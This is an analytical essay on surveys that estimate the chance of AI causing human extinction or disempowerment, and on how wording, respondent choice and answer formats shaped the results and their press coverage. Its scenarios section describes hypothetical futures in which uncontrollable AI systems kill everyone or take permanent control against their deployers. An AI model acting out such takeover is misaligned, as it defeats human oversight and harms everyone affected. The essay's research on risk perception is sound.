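In the ESPAI, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median only four points higher than those who had thought little about it, still far below the 25% at the summit. Thinking hard about AI risk seems to go with a much smaller increase than making a career of it, which is also what one would expect if self-selection explains most of safety researchers' higher estimates.

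The Harvard audience is another case of self-selection. Before the talk, they answered a question adapted from the ESPAI, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the ESPAI's 5%. Most of them were not academics, let alone safety researchers, but they had chosen to attend a talk about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die. How much they had already read about the subject made no significant difference to their first answers.

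The gap is too large for the choice of respondents alone to explain, though. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out a future in which governments step in. They also replaced the blank with seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%. The 2020 survey, by contrast, offered 33 options, nine of which were below 5%. Anyone inclined to choose the middle option would have picked 20% in the 2020 survey and 40–60% in Kestin and Soares's.

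Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the ESPAI's wording to survey 241 language models instead of people. Their estimate of 10% falls between the ESPAI's median and the summit's. Models learn from human writing, which may include reports of the ESPAI, so the result adds little to what the human surveys show about safety researchers.

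### How the gap divides

The means allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of respondents contributes. In each row below, the second group is closer to the debate about AI risk than the first:

| Groups compared | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers and philosophers of AI, 2012–13 poll | about 7% | about 20% | 13 points |
| ESPAI 2022 and the August 2020 survey | 15.7% | 23% | 7 points |
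| ESPAI 2023 (hundred-year version) and the 2026 summit | 14.4% | 34% | 20 points |
| ESPAI 2022 and the 2021 question on research | 15.7% | 30% | 14 points |
| ESPAI 2022 and the 2021 question on intentions | 15.7% | 40% | 24 points |

The last two rows show the gaps to be explained. The first three suggest that asking different respondents similar questions changes estimates by between 7 and 20 points. The choice of respondents could therefore explain the whole gap on research, and from under a third to more than four-fifths of the gap on intentions.

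Differences between the questions probably affected both ends of that range. The 2020 survey had a wider definition than the ESPAI, which should have increased its seven points, but its menu probably reduced them. The summit's 20 points are more likely to be too high than too low, because its question named no cause and didn't require disempowerment to be severe. The 13 points from the 2012–13 poll involve no change of wording, but that poll is more than a decade old, and philosophers of AI are a different group from safety researchers. A reasonable guess is that the choice of respondents accounts for most of the gap on research and about half of the gap on intentions. Wording, the high share of respondents from MIRI and chance would account for the rest.

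The surveys were also taken at different times. This probably matters little for Bensinger's 2021 survey, which fell between the ESPAI rounds of 2016 and 2022, because the ESPAI's mean for extinction or disempowerment hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. It may matter more for the summit, which took place more than two years after the latest published ESPAI answers. AI systems improved greatly in that time, and attendees put the date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence at 2033, while the ESPAI respondents of 2023 had given 2047 for HLMI, which is a stricter standard. If AI researchers in general have also become more worried since 2023, the true gap between the two groups is smaller than 20 points, and wording would have to explain more of the difference found in 2021.

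## How much do stricter definitions and other answer formats change the result?

A 2022 forecasting tournament asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2100, a definition that left out disempowerment. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the superforecasters had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about the next two years, and the experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. From June to October, both groups made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued in teams. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much.

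| Respondents | What counts | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, hundred-year version | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 2123 | 5% |
| Tournament, general existential-risk experts | Extinction | 2100 | 4.75% |
| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

### How much lower does "extinction only" make the answers?

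The stricter definition could by itself explain why the AI experts' median was 3% and the ESPAI's was 5%. A researcher who gives extinction or severe disempowerment a 5% chance, and thinks literal extinction makes up 60% of that, would answer 3% to the stricter question. But the two groups of respondents also differed. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so they might well have given more than 5% under the ESPAI's wording. In that case, the definition lowered their answers by more than the two-point gap between the medians.

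Nobody knows how much of the ESPAI's probability is for literal extinction. AI Impacts sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents commented on other risks and AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction.

The definition is a weaker explanation for the superforecasters' 0.38%. The AI experts read the same definition and gave an estimate eight times as high, so it can account for that gap only if it lowered the superforecasters' answers more. It may have, since several teams argued that killing almost everyone would be extraordinarily hard, even for a hostile AI. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, while the tournament counted an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. This is a good argument against extinction, but it does little to rule out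 disempowerment, because an AI could run the world without tracking down every remote village.

The superforecasters also gave a higher figure for a less severe outcome. Their median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period was 2.13%, nearly six times their figure for extinction. That question still left out futures in which AI takes control and most people live.

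### The same people under a wider definition

A smaller study in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, asked 22 people both a strict question and a broad one. Eleven were sceptical about AI risk (mostly superforecasters) and 11 were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks on the subject.

The strict question was about an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's population stays below a million, or its yearly output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. The broad question covered the next thousand years. It included extinction, a halving of the population because of AI with the wrong goals, and a fall in people's average well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

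| Group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Any of the broader set within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 30% |
| Concerned | 20% | 40% |

The sceptics' median rose 250-fold, while the concerned group's only doubled. The two groups gave fairly similar answers to the broad question, although they had seemed to disagree completely.

The outcomes and the deadline changed together, but a rough calculation can separate their effects if the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years. The 77 years to 2100 would then contain about 2.3% (0.077 × 30%), so the longer period would account for a factor of 13 and the wider set of outcomes for a factor of about 19. The deadline probably accounts for more than this, because the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, which suggests they put little of the danger in this century.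 The 30% is also a total for several outcomes that the institute listed separately. This may have raised it, since on Tversky and Koehler's account of judgement, people tend to give an event a higher total probability when its parts are named.

A strict definition therefore probably lowers superforecasters' answers several-fold, and has much less effect on the answers of people who already expect AI to go badly. This could explain a good part of the gap between 0.38% and the ESPAI's 5%, but 11 sceptics and an assumed even spread are not enough to determine how much.

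### A cause that dropped out of the question

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts answered some further questions. These supposed that AGI had arrived by 2070.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

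(The first row differs from the tournament medians because it includes only people who took the later survey.)

The medians don't show that assuming AGI made any difference. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled in the later questions, which assumed AGI, but those questions also left out the words "AI causes", so extinction through nuclear war or a pandemic would count. That omission could explain the whole rise. In the main tournament, without assuming anything about AGI, superforecasters had already given a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 from any cause, and experts of all kinds had given 6%, the same figures as in the second row. Participants may well have had AI in mind when they answered the later questions.

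The last two rows differ only in the date. Extending the deadline by a century tripled the superforecasters' median and raised the AI experts' by one percentage point. A deadline lowers estimates most among people who expect the danger to come late. The small change among AI experts agrees with the ESPAI, where the hundred-year limit lowered the mean only a little.

### The "1 in X" experiment

The largest effect of an answer format comes from the tournament organisers' survey of the public. In percentages, 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including these:

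- 1 in 2 that a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000 that lightning kills a given person during their lifetime
- 1 in 10,000,000 that a random newborn becomes president of the United States

They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

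The examples and the format changed together, so either could be responsible. People may have taken the example of 1 in 10 million as a guide to what a small chance looks like. Or they may have started from a vague belief, such as "possible but extremely unlikely", and looked for a number that sounded right. A reader of the results argued that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of extinction risk and 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one, although they are equal.

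Another reader proposed a test in which some people would see the rare events but answer in percentages, and others would see everyday examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, and answer in the form "1 in X". If only the first group gave tiny answers, the cause would be the rare events used as examples.

Very small probabilities are hard to express both as percentages and as "1 in X" frequencies. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), frequencies may work better below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But people who compare "1 in X" figures can mistake a larger X for a larger chance. If some of the graduates made this mistake when answering, they unintentionally lowered the median.

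There is also reason to doubt that the lower answers are better. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, and extinction from natural causes roughly ten times lower, at about 1 in 14,000. The graduates' estimate for all causes together, 1 in 15 million, is about a thousand times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for natural causes alone. Most of the graduates had probably never thought about the subject, and they seem to have had no stable estimate that could be elicited in either format.

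### Could researchers' 5% really mean a tiny chance?

If AI researchers reacted as the graduates did, the ESPAI's 5% would mean very little. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would reduce 5% to 1 in 12,000.

AI Impacts considers this unlikely for several reasons. The effect is extreme, and AI Impacts knows of only one case in which researchers have observed it. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to write a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%. If 5% means less than 1%, it is also unclear what 10% or 50% means. Finally, if careful thought about small probabilities made people lower their estimates, those who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should give lower figures than others, but their figures are similar or slightly higher.

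The argument about whole numbers counts against the idea that people round a tiny probability up to the nearest available number, but it doesn't rule out other effects of the answer format. The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5% in one format, which rounding can't explain either, and it fell to 1 in 15 million in another.

A better reason to think that researchers differ is that a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome 0%. Those who considered the danger negligible were therefore able to say so, and did. AI Impacts acknowledges that many of those zeros may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with such fractions would not change the median.

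The tournament also offers some evidence. Its participants used decimals freely (the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%), had months to think, and could read other people's objections, but the AI experts still gave 3%. Their figure was not fully independent of earlier surveys, because the background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. In the 2020 survey, very small answer options did not push safety specialists' estimates close to zero. They gave a median of 10% from a menu that began at 0.0001%.

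An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts because most of them already had considered views. That seems right, but most ESPAI respondents have not studied AI risk in depth, so the effect on them may be larger. Giving a random part of the next ESPAI sample a "1 in X" blank with no examples would test this.

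Testing wordings on language models first would be cheap, although their answers can't replace people's. Kauk told 241 models to use as many decimal places as they needed, and the middle 90% of their answers still lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk gave every model the same English wording and left variations to later work.

### What if researchers name their own worry?

All of these surveys supplied the disaster and collected a number. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did the reverse. In the summer of 2024, they had AI researchers answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories:

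| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam, a member of the team, presented the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

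The survey can't support that answer, because respondents named only their greatest worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI destroys humanity may still name disinformation, because they are nearly certain that AI will spread it widely in elections. If every AI researcher answered this way, the ESPAI would report a median of 5% and O'Donovan's team would find that nobody put existential risk first. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may worry about it more than anything else.

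The 3.4% also covers less than the ESPAI's phrase, because disempowerment and loss of control were separate categories. The three categories add up to 8.4%, but their combined share may be lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

The open answers are somewhat at odds with the ESPAI's highest estimates, however. In 2023 a quarter of respondents put extinction or disempowerment at 19% or more, and it would be odd if most of them worried more about something else. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one researcher in 20 gave 70% or more, roughly the same share as named such risks unprompted. Researchers who answered between 20% and 50% are harder to find in the open answers. Some may have been guessing, as people do when a single blank makes 50% look like a natural starting point.

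Different samples could also explain the tension. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had posted papers in AI and related fields to an online archive, including scientists who only apply AI and social scientists who study it. The ESPAI invited people who had published in six leading venues.

#### Which survey had the better response?

AI Impacts contrasts its own response rate of 15% with 4% for the other survey. But O'Donovan's team report 7.6%. The figures differ because they count different things:

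| | O'Donovan and colleagues | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Started, or gave at least one answer | 7.6% | 15% |
| Reached the end | 5.3% | 14% |
| In the analysis | 4.3% | 15% |

O'Donovan's team sent 99,516 invitations, and 7,595 people started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, leaving out people who stopped early or did not tick the consent box. Measured the same way, the ESPAI's response rate was two to four times as high. The ESPAI's $50 payment probably explains part of the difference, since O'Donovan's team offered no payment.

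A lower response rate leaves more room for bias but doesn't show its direction, and 85% of the people the ESPAI contacted also didn't respond. Response rates aren't needed to explain the difference between the two results, because estimating a probability is different from naming a greatest worry. Support for a slowdown, which Sandle reported, is different again, since people could favour one because of jobs or misinformation as easily as because of extinction.

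### Does asking about extinction promote the idea?

Some researchers object to the ESPAI's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that their framing inherently promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. One of his objections was that some questions assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

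That assumption can't be what makes the estimates high, because the extinction-or-disempowerment question doesn't include it and still had the higher mean in 2023.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey. He complained to Scientific American of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified. A more specific question would not necessarily have produced lower estimates. The median was twice as high for the loss-of-control version, which at least names a cause.

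Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In its later FAQ, AI Impacts adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, which, if true, would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. These are fair reasons to ask the question, but they don't show whether mentioning extinction raises the answers. The ESPAI can't show this either, because all its questions on disaster mention extinction.

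The simplest test would be to remove the words "e.g. human extinction" from the five-outcome question for a random half of respondents. A weaker test, using existing data, would be to compare the "extremely bad" answers of people who had already considered everyday risks, such as misinformation, with those of people who had not.

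## Which questions count a future in which humanity survives but much of its value is lost?

The words "e.g. human extinction" give respondents one example of an extremely bad outcome and leave them to decide what else belongs with it. The other questions are more specific, but they draw the line in different places. Five invented futures show where:

- Extinction: AI systems that nobody can control kill everyone.
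- No say: such systems take over for good. Humans live on, but have no influence over what happens.
- A tenth: humans stay in charge and prosper, but the future is only a tenth as good as it could have been.
- Competition: AI systems run most firms and states, and those that put growth ahead of anything worth having slowly crowd out the rest. Nobody seizes power.
- Successors: humans die out, and the AI systems that replace them live well.

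In the futures where humans go extinct or have no say, the AI systems defy the people who deployed them, and more safety research would have prevented it. The descriptions of the other three futures don't specify a cause.

| Question | Extinction | No say | A tenth | Competition | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question | Counted | Unclear | Not counted | Unclear | Counted |
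| Extinction-or-disempowerment question | Counted | Counted | Not counted | Unclear | Counted |
| Loss-of-control version | Counted | Counted | Not counted | Unclear | Unclear |
| Value-loss question on research | Counted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Value-loss question on intentions | Counted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2020 definition | Counted | Unclear | Counted | Counted | Unclear |

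The last row gives the definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI used in the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers. The hundred-year version gets the same marks as the extinction-or-disempowerment question, provided that the future described occurs within the hundred years.

### A prosperous future that falls far short

None of the ESPAI's questions on disaster counts a future in which humanity reaches a tenth of what was possible, because humans in that future are alive, in charge and doing well. In the five-outcome question, a researcher could even rate it "extremely good", since it might still be far better than life today and the example given for that outcome is "rapid growth in human flourishing". The same researcher could consistently count it as an existential catastrophe in the 2020 survey.

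The 2020 definition explicitly includes such futures, as the result of humanity's "suboptimal use of AI". One reader objected that the definition merges the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little, which call for opposite responses. The survey team agreed that it merges them but thought this was reasonable, because humanity could avoid either by making different decisions about AI.

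Whether a future counts in the value-loss questions depends on what caused the loss. A loss of nine-tenths of the future's value is drastic by nearly any standard, though people disagree about smaller losses. The question on intentions would count a future in which humanity relies on AI advisers to plan the settlement of other galaxies and they steer it towards plans that nobody would have chosen with a full understanding of them. It would not count one in which people decide to leave most galaxies empty and their AI systems obey.

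### Losing value without a takeover

Competition could waste the future without anyone planning it. Suppose that two AI-run firms start out equal. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other spends part of its income on things people care about, such as art and looking after the old, and grows by 9%. The more generous firm's share of their combined wealth would shrink like this:

After 100 years: 1 ÷ (1 + (1.10 ÷ 1.09)^100) ≈ 29%

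After 500 years: 1 ÷ (1 + (1.10 ÷ 1.09)^500) ≈ 1%

Both firms get richer every year and neither attacks the other, but almost all the wealth ends up with the firm that buys nothing worth having.

The extinction-or-disempowerment question counts this future only if it leaves humans powerless. People might keep their votes and property while losing a little influence each year, so each respondent would have to decide how little influence counts as "severe" disempowerment. The hundred-year version could easily leave out the loss, because the generous firm still has 29% of the wealth at the end of that period.

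A future like this clearly fits the phrase "drastically less than it could have been". But the AI systems may have done exactly what the firms' owners wanted, in which case the question on intentions would exclude this future. Technical safety research might not have helped, since the problem is competition. The 2020 definition is broad enough to count this future, because better governance of AI could have prevented the loss.

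The 2020 survey also included a similar scenario, from the first part of *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In it, AI makes society ever better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, at the expense of those that aren't. When the safety researchers surveyed divided the probability of an AI catastrophe among scenarios, this one had about the same median as war or misuse.

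### Whose loss counts?

A permanent and total loss of human influence is the clearest case of the ESPAI's "disempowerment", but the future might not lose much value, because the AI systems in charge might run the world well. Respondents to the five-outcome question could therefore disagree about whether this future is "extremely bad".

The opposite happens when humans die out and their successors flourish. The ESPAI's general question counts this future because it concerns human extinction. The usual definition of existential catastrophe might not, because it concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, which would still exist. Someone who values the successors' lives as much as human ones might see no catastrophe at all. The loss-of-control version is unclear here for another reason, since humans might have stepped aside on purpose. So the ESPAI's questions count some futures that questions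 about value might leave out, and are not simply narrower.

None of the ESPAI's questions clearly covers a future in which a small group of people uses obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. Most people would have no say, but "disempowerment of the human species" may not describe a future in which a few humans hold all the power. The question on intentions excludes this future because the AI does what its deployers want.

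Many researchers worry about such a future. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The interviewees most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and about AI-assisted progress speeding up out of public view. In the 2023 ESPAI, 73% of those who rated the scenarios thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern.

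### How far apart could one person's answers be?

Suppose a researcher is certain that HLMI will exist and gives extinction a 3% chance, no say 4%, a tenth 10%, competition 8% and successors 1%. The remaining 74% is for futures that go well. The researcher's lowest consistent answer to each question is the sum of the futures that clearly count, and the highest also includes the unclear ones:

| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
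|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question ("extremely bad") | 4% | 16% |
| Extinction-or-disempowerment question | 8% | 16% |
| Loss-of-control version | 7% | 16% |
| Either value-loss question | 3% | 26% |
| 2020 definition | 21% | 26% |

The value-loss questions allow the widest range of answers because the answer depends so much on why the value was lost. The 2020 definition allows the narrowest range, and even the lowest answer in it is higher than any this researcher could consistently give in the ESPAI.

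### What did ESPAI respondents have in mind?

AI Impacts included disempowerment because it wanted to cover scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", even if some people are still alive. But this means nobody can tell how much of a 5% answer is the probability that everyone dies. AI Impacts suspects it may be a small part, but doesn't say how many written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction, and people who write comments may not be typical.

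This suspicion is compatible with Grace and colleagues' suggestion that extinction or similar disempowerment made up most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined, since most respondents could have been thinking of disempowerment. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud as they take the survey, and could ask these people what they picture when they read the word.

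The ratings of concern offer indirect evidence. In 2023, 1,345 participants rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Of these participants, 47% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for a scenario in which near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless. This could happen without anyone dying or losing a war against machines, because people would have no work to bargain with.

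The figure is striking because other participants in the same survey did not expect full automation to become 50% likely until 2116. If those who rated the scenario had similar expectations, many of them were seriously concerned about something they thought unlikely within 30 years, presumably because they thought it would be very bad. But near-full automation could come sooner than full automation, so they may also have considered the scenario fairly likely.

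Another scenario, in which very powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce people's role in decisions, is closer to the ESPAI's idea of disempowerment. Grace and colleagues ranked the 11 scenarios by how many people chose "extreme concern", and this one came tenth, although more than 30% thought it deserved at least substantial concern. A scenario in which a powerful AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe came seventh. This ranking is a little surprising if most respondents had disempowerment in mind when they estimated the chance of disaster. However, a reduced role in decisions is much milder than permanent and severe disempowerment, and 30 years may be too short for a gradual loss of influence to go far.

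Researchers also doubted that AI systems would try to gain power. Respondents to the 2023 survey rated how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits, and taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median rating below "even chance". But 54% considered the problem Russell warned about, that advanced AI may do what people literally ask and not what they really want, very important or among the most important in the field. An AI system that follows instructions too literally could destroy much of the future's value without rebelling, even if humanity survives. It could also kill everyone, so the answers don't show which outcome respondents feared.

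### How "disempowerment" dropped out of the news

The 2023 survey did not ask researchers for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. But when the results came out in January 2024, the headlines were all versions of the same claim, according to Scientific American: that researchers saw a 5% chance AI could do so.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* put the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" at 5%. This leaves out disempowerment and mixes up two questions, because the median for loss of control was 10%. The survey found that 48% of optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but the article reported that roughly half gave extinction a "non-zero possibility". IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) quoted the survey question almost word for word but stopped at "human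 extinction". It also called the 5% an average, although the mean was 16.2%.

Other outlets kept more of the wording. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) used only "extinction" in the headline but referred to an "extinction-level event" in the text. TIME wrote of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes", and VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* mentioned disempowerment.

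AI Impacts was more careful than most of the press, but not always. Its 4 January 2024 post announcing the results, which DailyAI quoted, included the phrase "human extinction or similar", and the paper's abstract refers to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". But the section reporting the answers is headed "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and a caption describes "three questions on human extinction". A journalist who skimmed the headings and charts could easily have missed that the questions also covered disempowerment.

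AI Impacts itself warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary if many respondents had something else in mind, and that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may suggest different causes. The size of the error depends on how respondents divided their estimates between the two outcomes. If half of a typical 5% answer is for disempowerment, the estimate for extinction is only 2.5%, and reporting "a 5% chance of extinction" doubles it.

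Astral Codex Ten made a different mistake with the 2016 survey, reporting that 5% of 1,634 experts predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. The 5% was the median probability respondents gave to that outcome, and 1,634 was the number of people invited to take the survey.

Shortening a question when reporting it can also make a narrow question sound broad. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) quotes an early report in The Economist that the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3.9% chance to an "existential catastrophe", defined as fewer than 5,000 humans surviving. A reader who knew the term's usual meaning would expect the figure to include futures in which billions of people survive but have no power.

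News coverage still sometimes substitutes extinction for a broader risk. Chivers (2026) reported in September that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Humans could survive such a loss, but the headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, mentions only extinction.

AI Impacts has released results from the 2024 ESPAI, so the 2023 answers are no longer the latest. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the researchers' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", without specifying a particular disaster.

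### Surveys that ask about survival separately

Few surveys have asked separately about extinction and about survival in a much worse world. Kestin and Soares kept extinction and disempowerment in one question when they adapted the ESPAI's wording, and so did the organisers of the 2026 summit.

A poll of the American public came closer. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. Of these, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. At least 10% therefore considered loss of control likely but not the destruction of humanity. The poll doesn't show how bad they expected life to be if humans lost control of AI.

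The best example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study of sceptical and concerned forecasters. Its broader set of bad outcomes included a steep fall in average well-being, which humanity could survive. The sceptics gave the whole set a median probability of 30%.

Even that set would leave out the prosperous future that reaches a tenth of its potential, because it measures how badly people fare, not how much better the future could have been. It would count the no-say and competition futures only if they made people miserable or killed a large part of the population.

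An ESPAI question could separate these outcomes by asking for the chance of human extinction first, and then for the chance of a drastic loss of value if humanity survives. The total would be:

P(drastic loss) = P(extinction) + P(survival) × P(drastic loss | survival)

Someone who answered 3% and 20% would have a total of 22.4% (3% + 0.97 × 20%), of which extinction makes up less than a seventh. This total assumes that extinction is always a drastic loss, which a person who values the successors might dispute. Because splitting a question can raise the total, a random half of the respondents should estimate the total directly.
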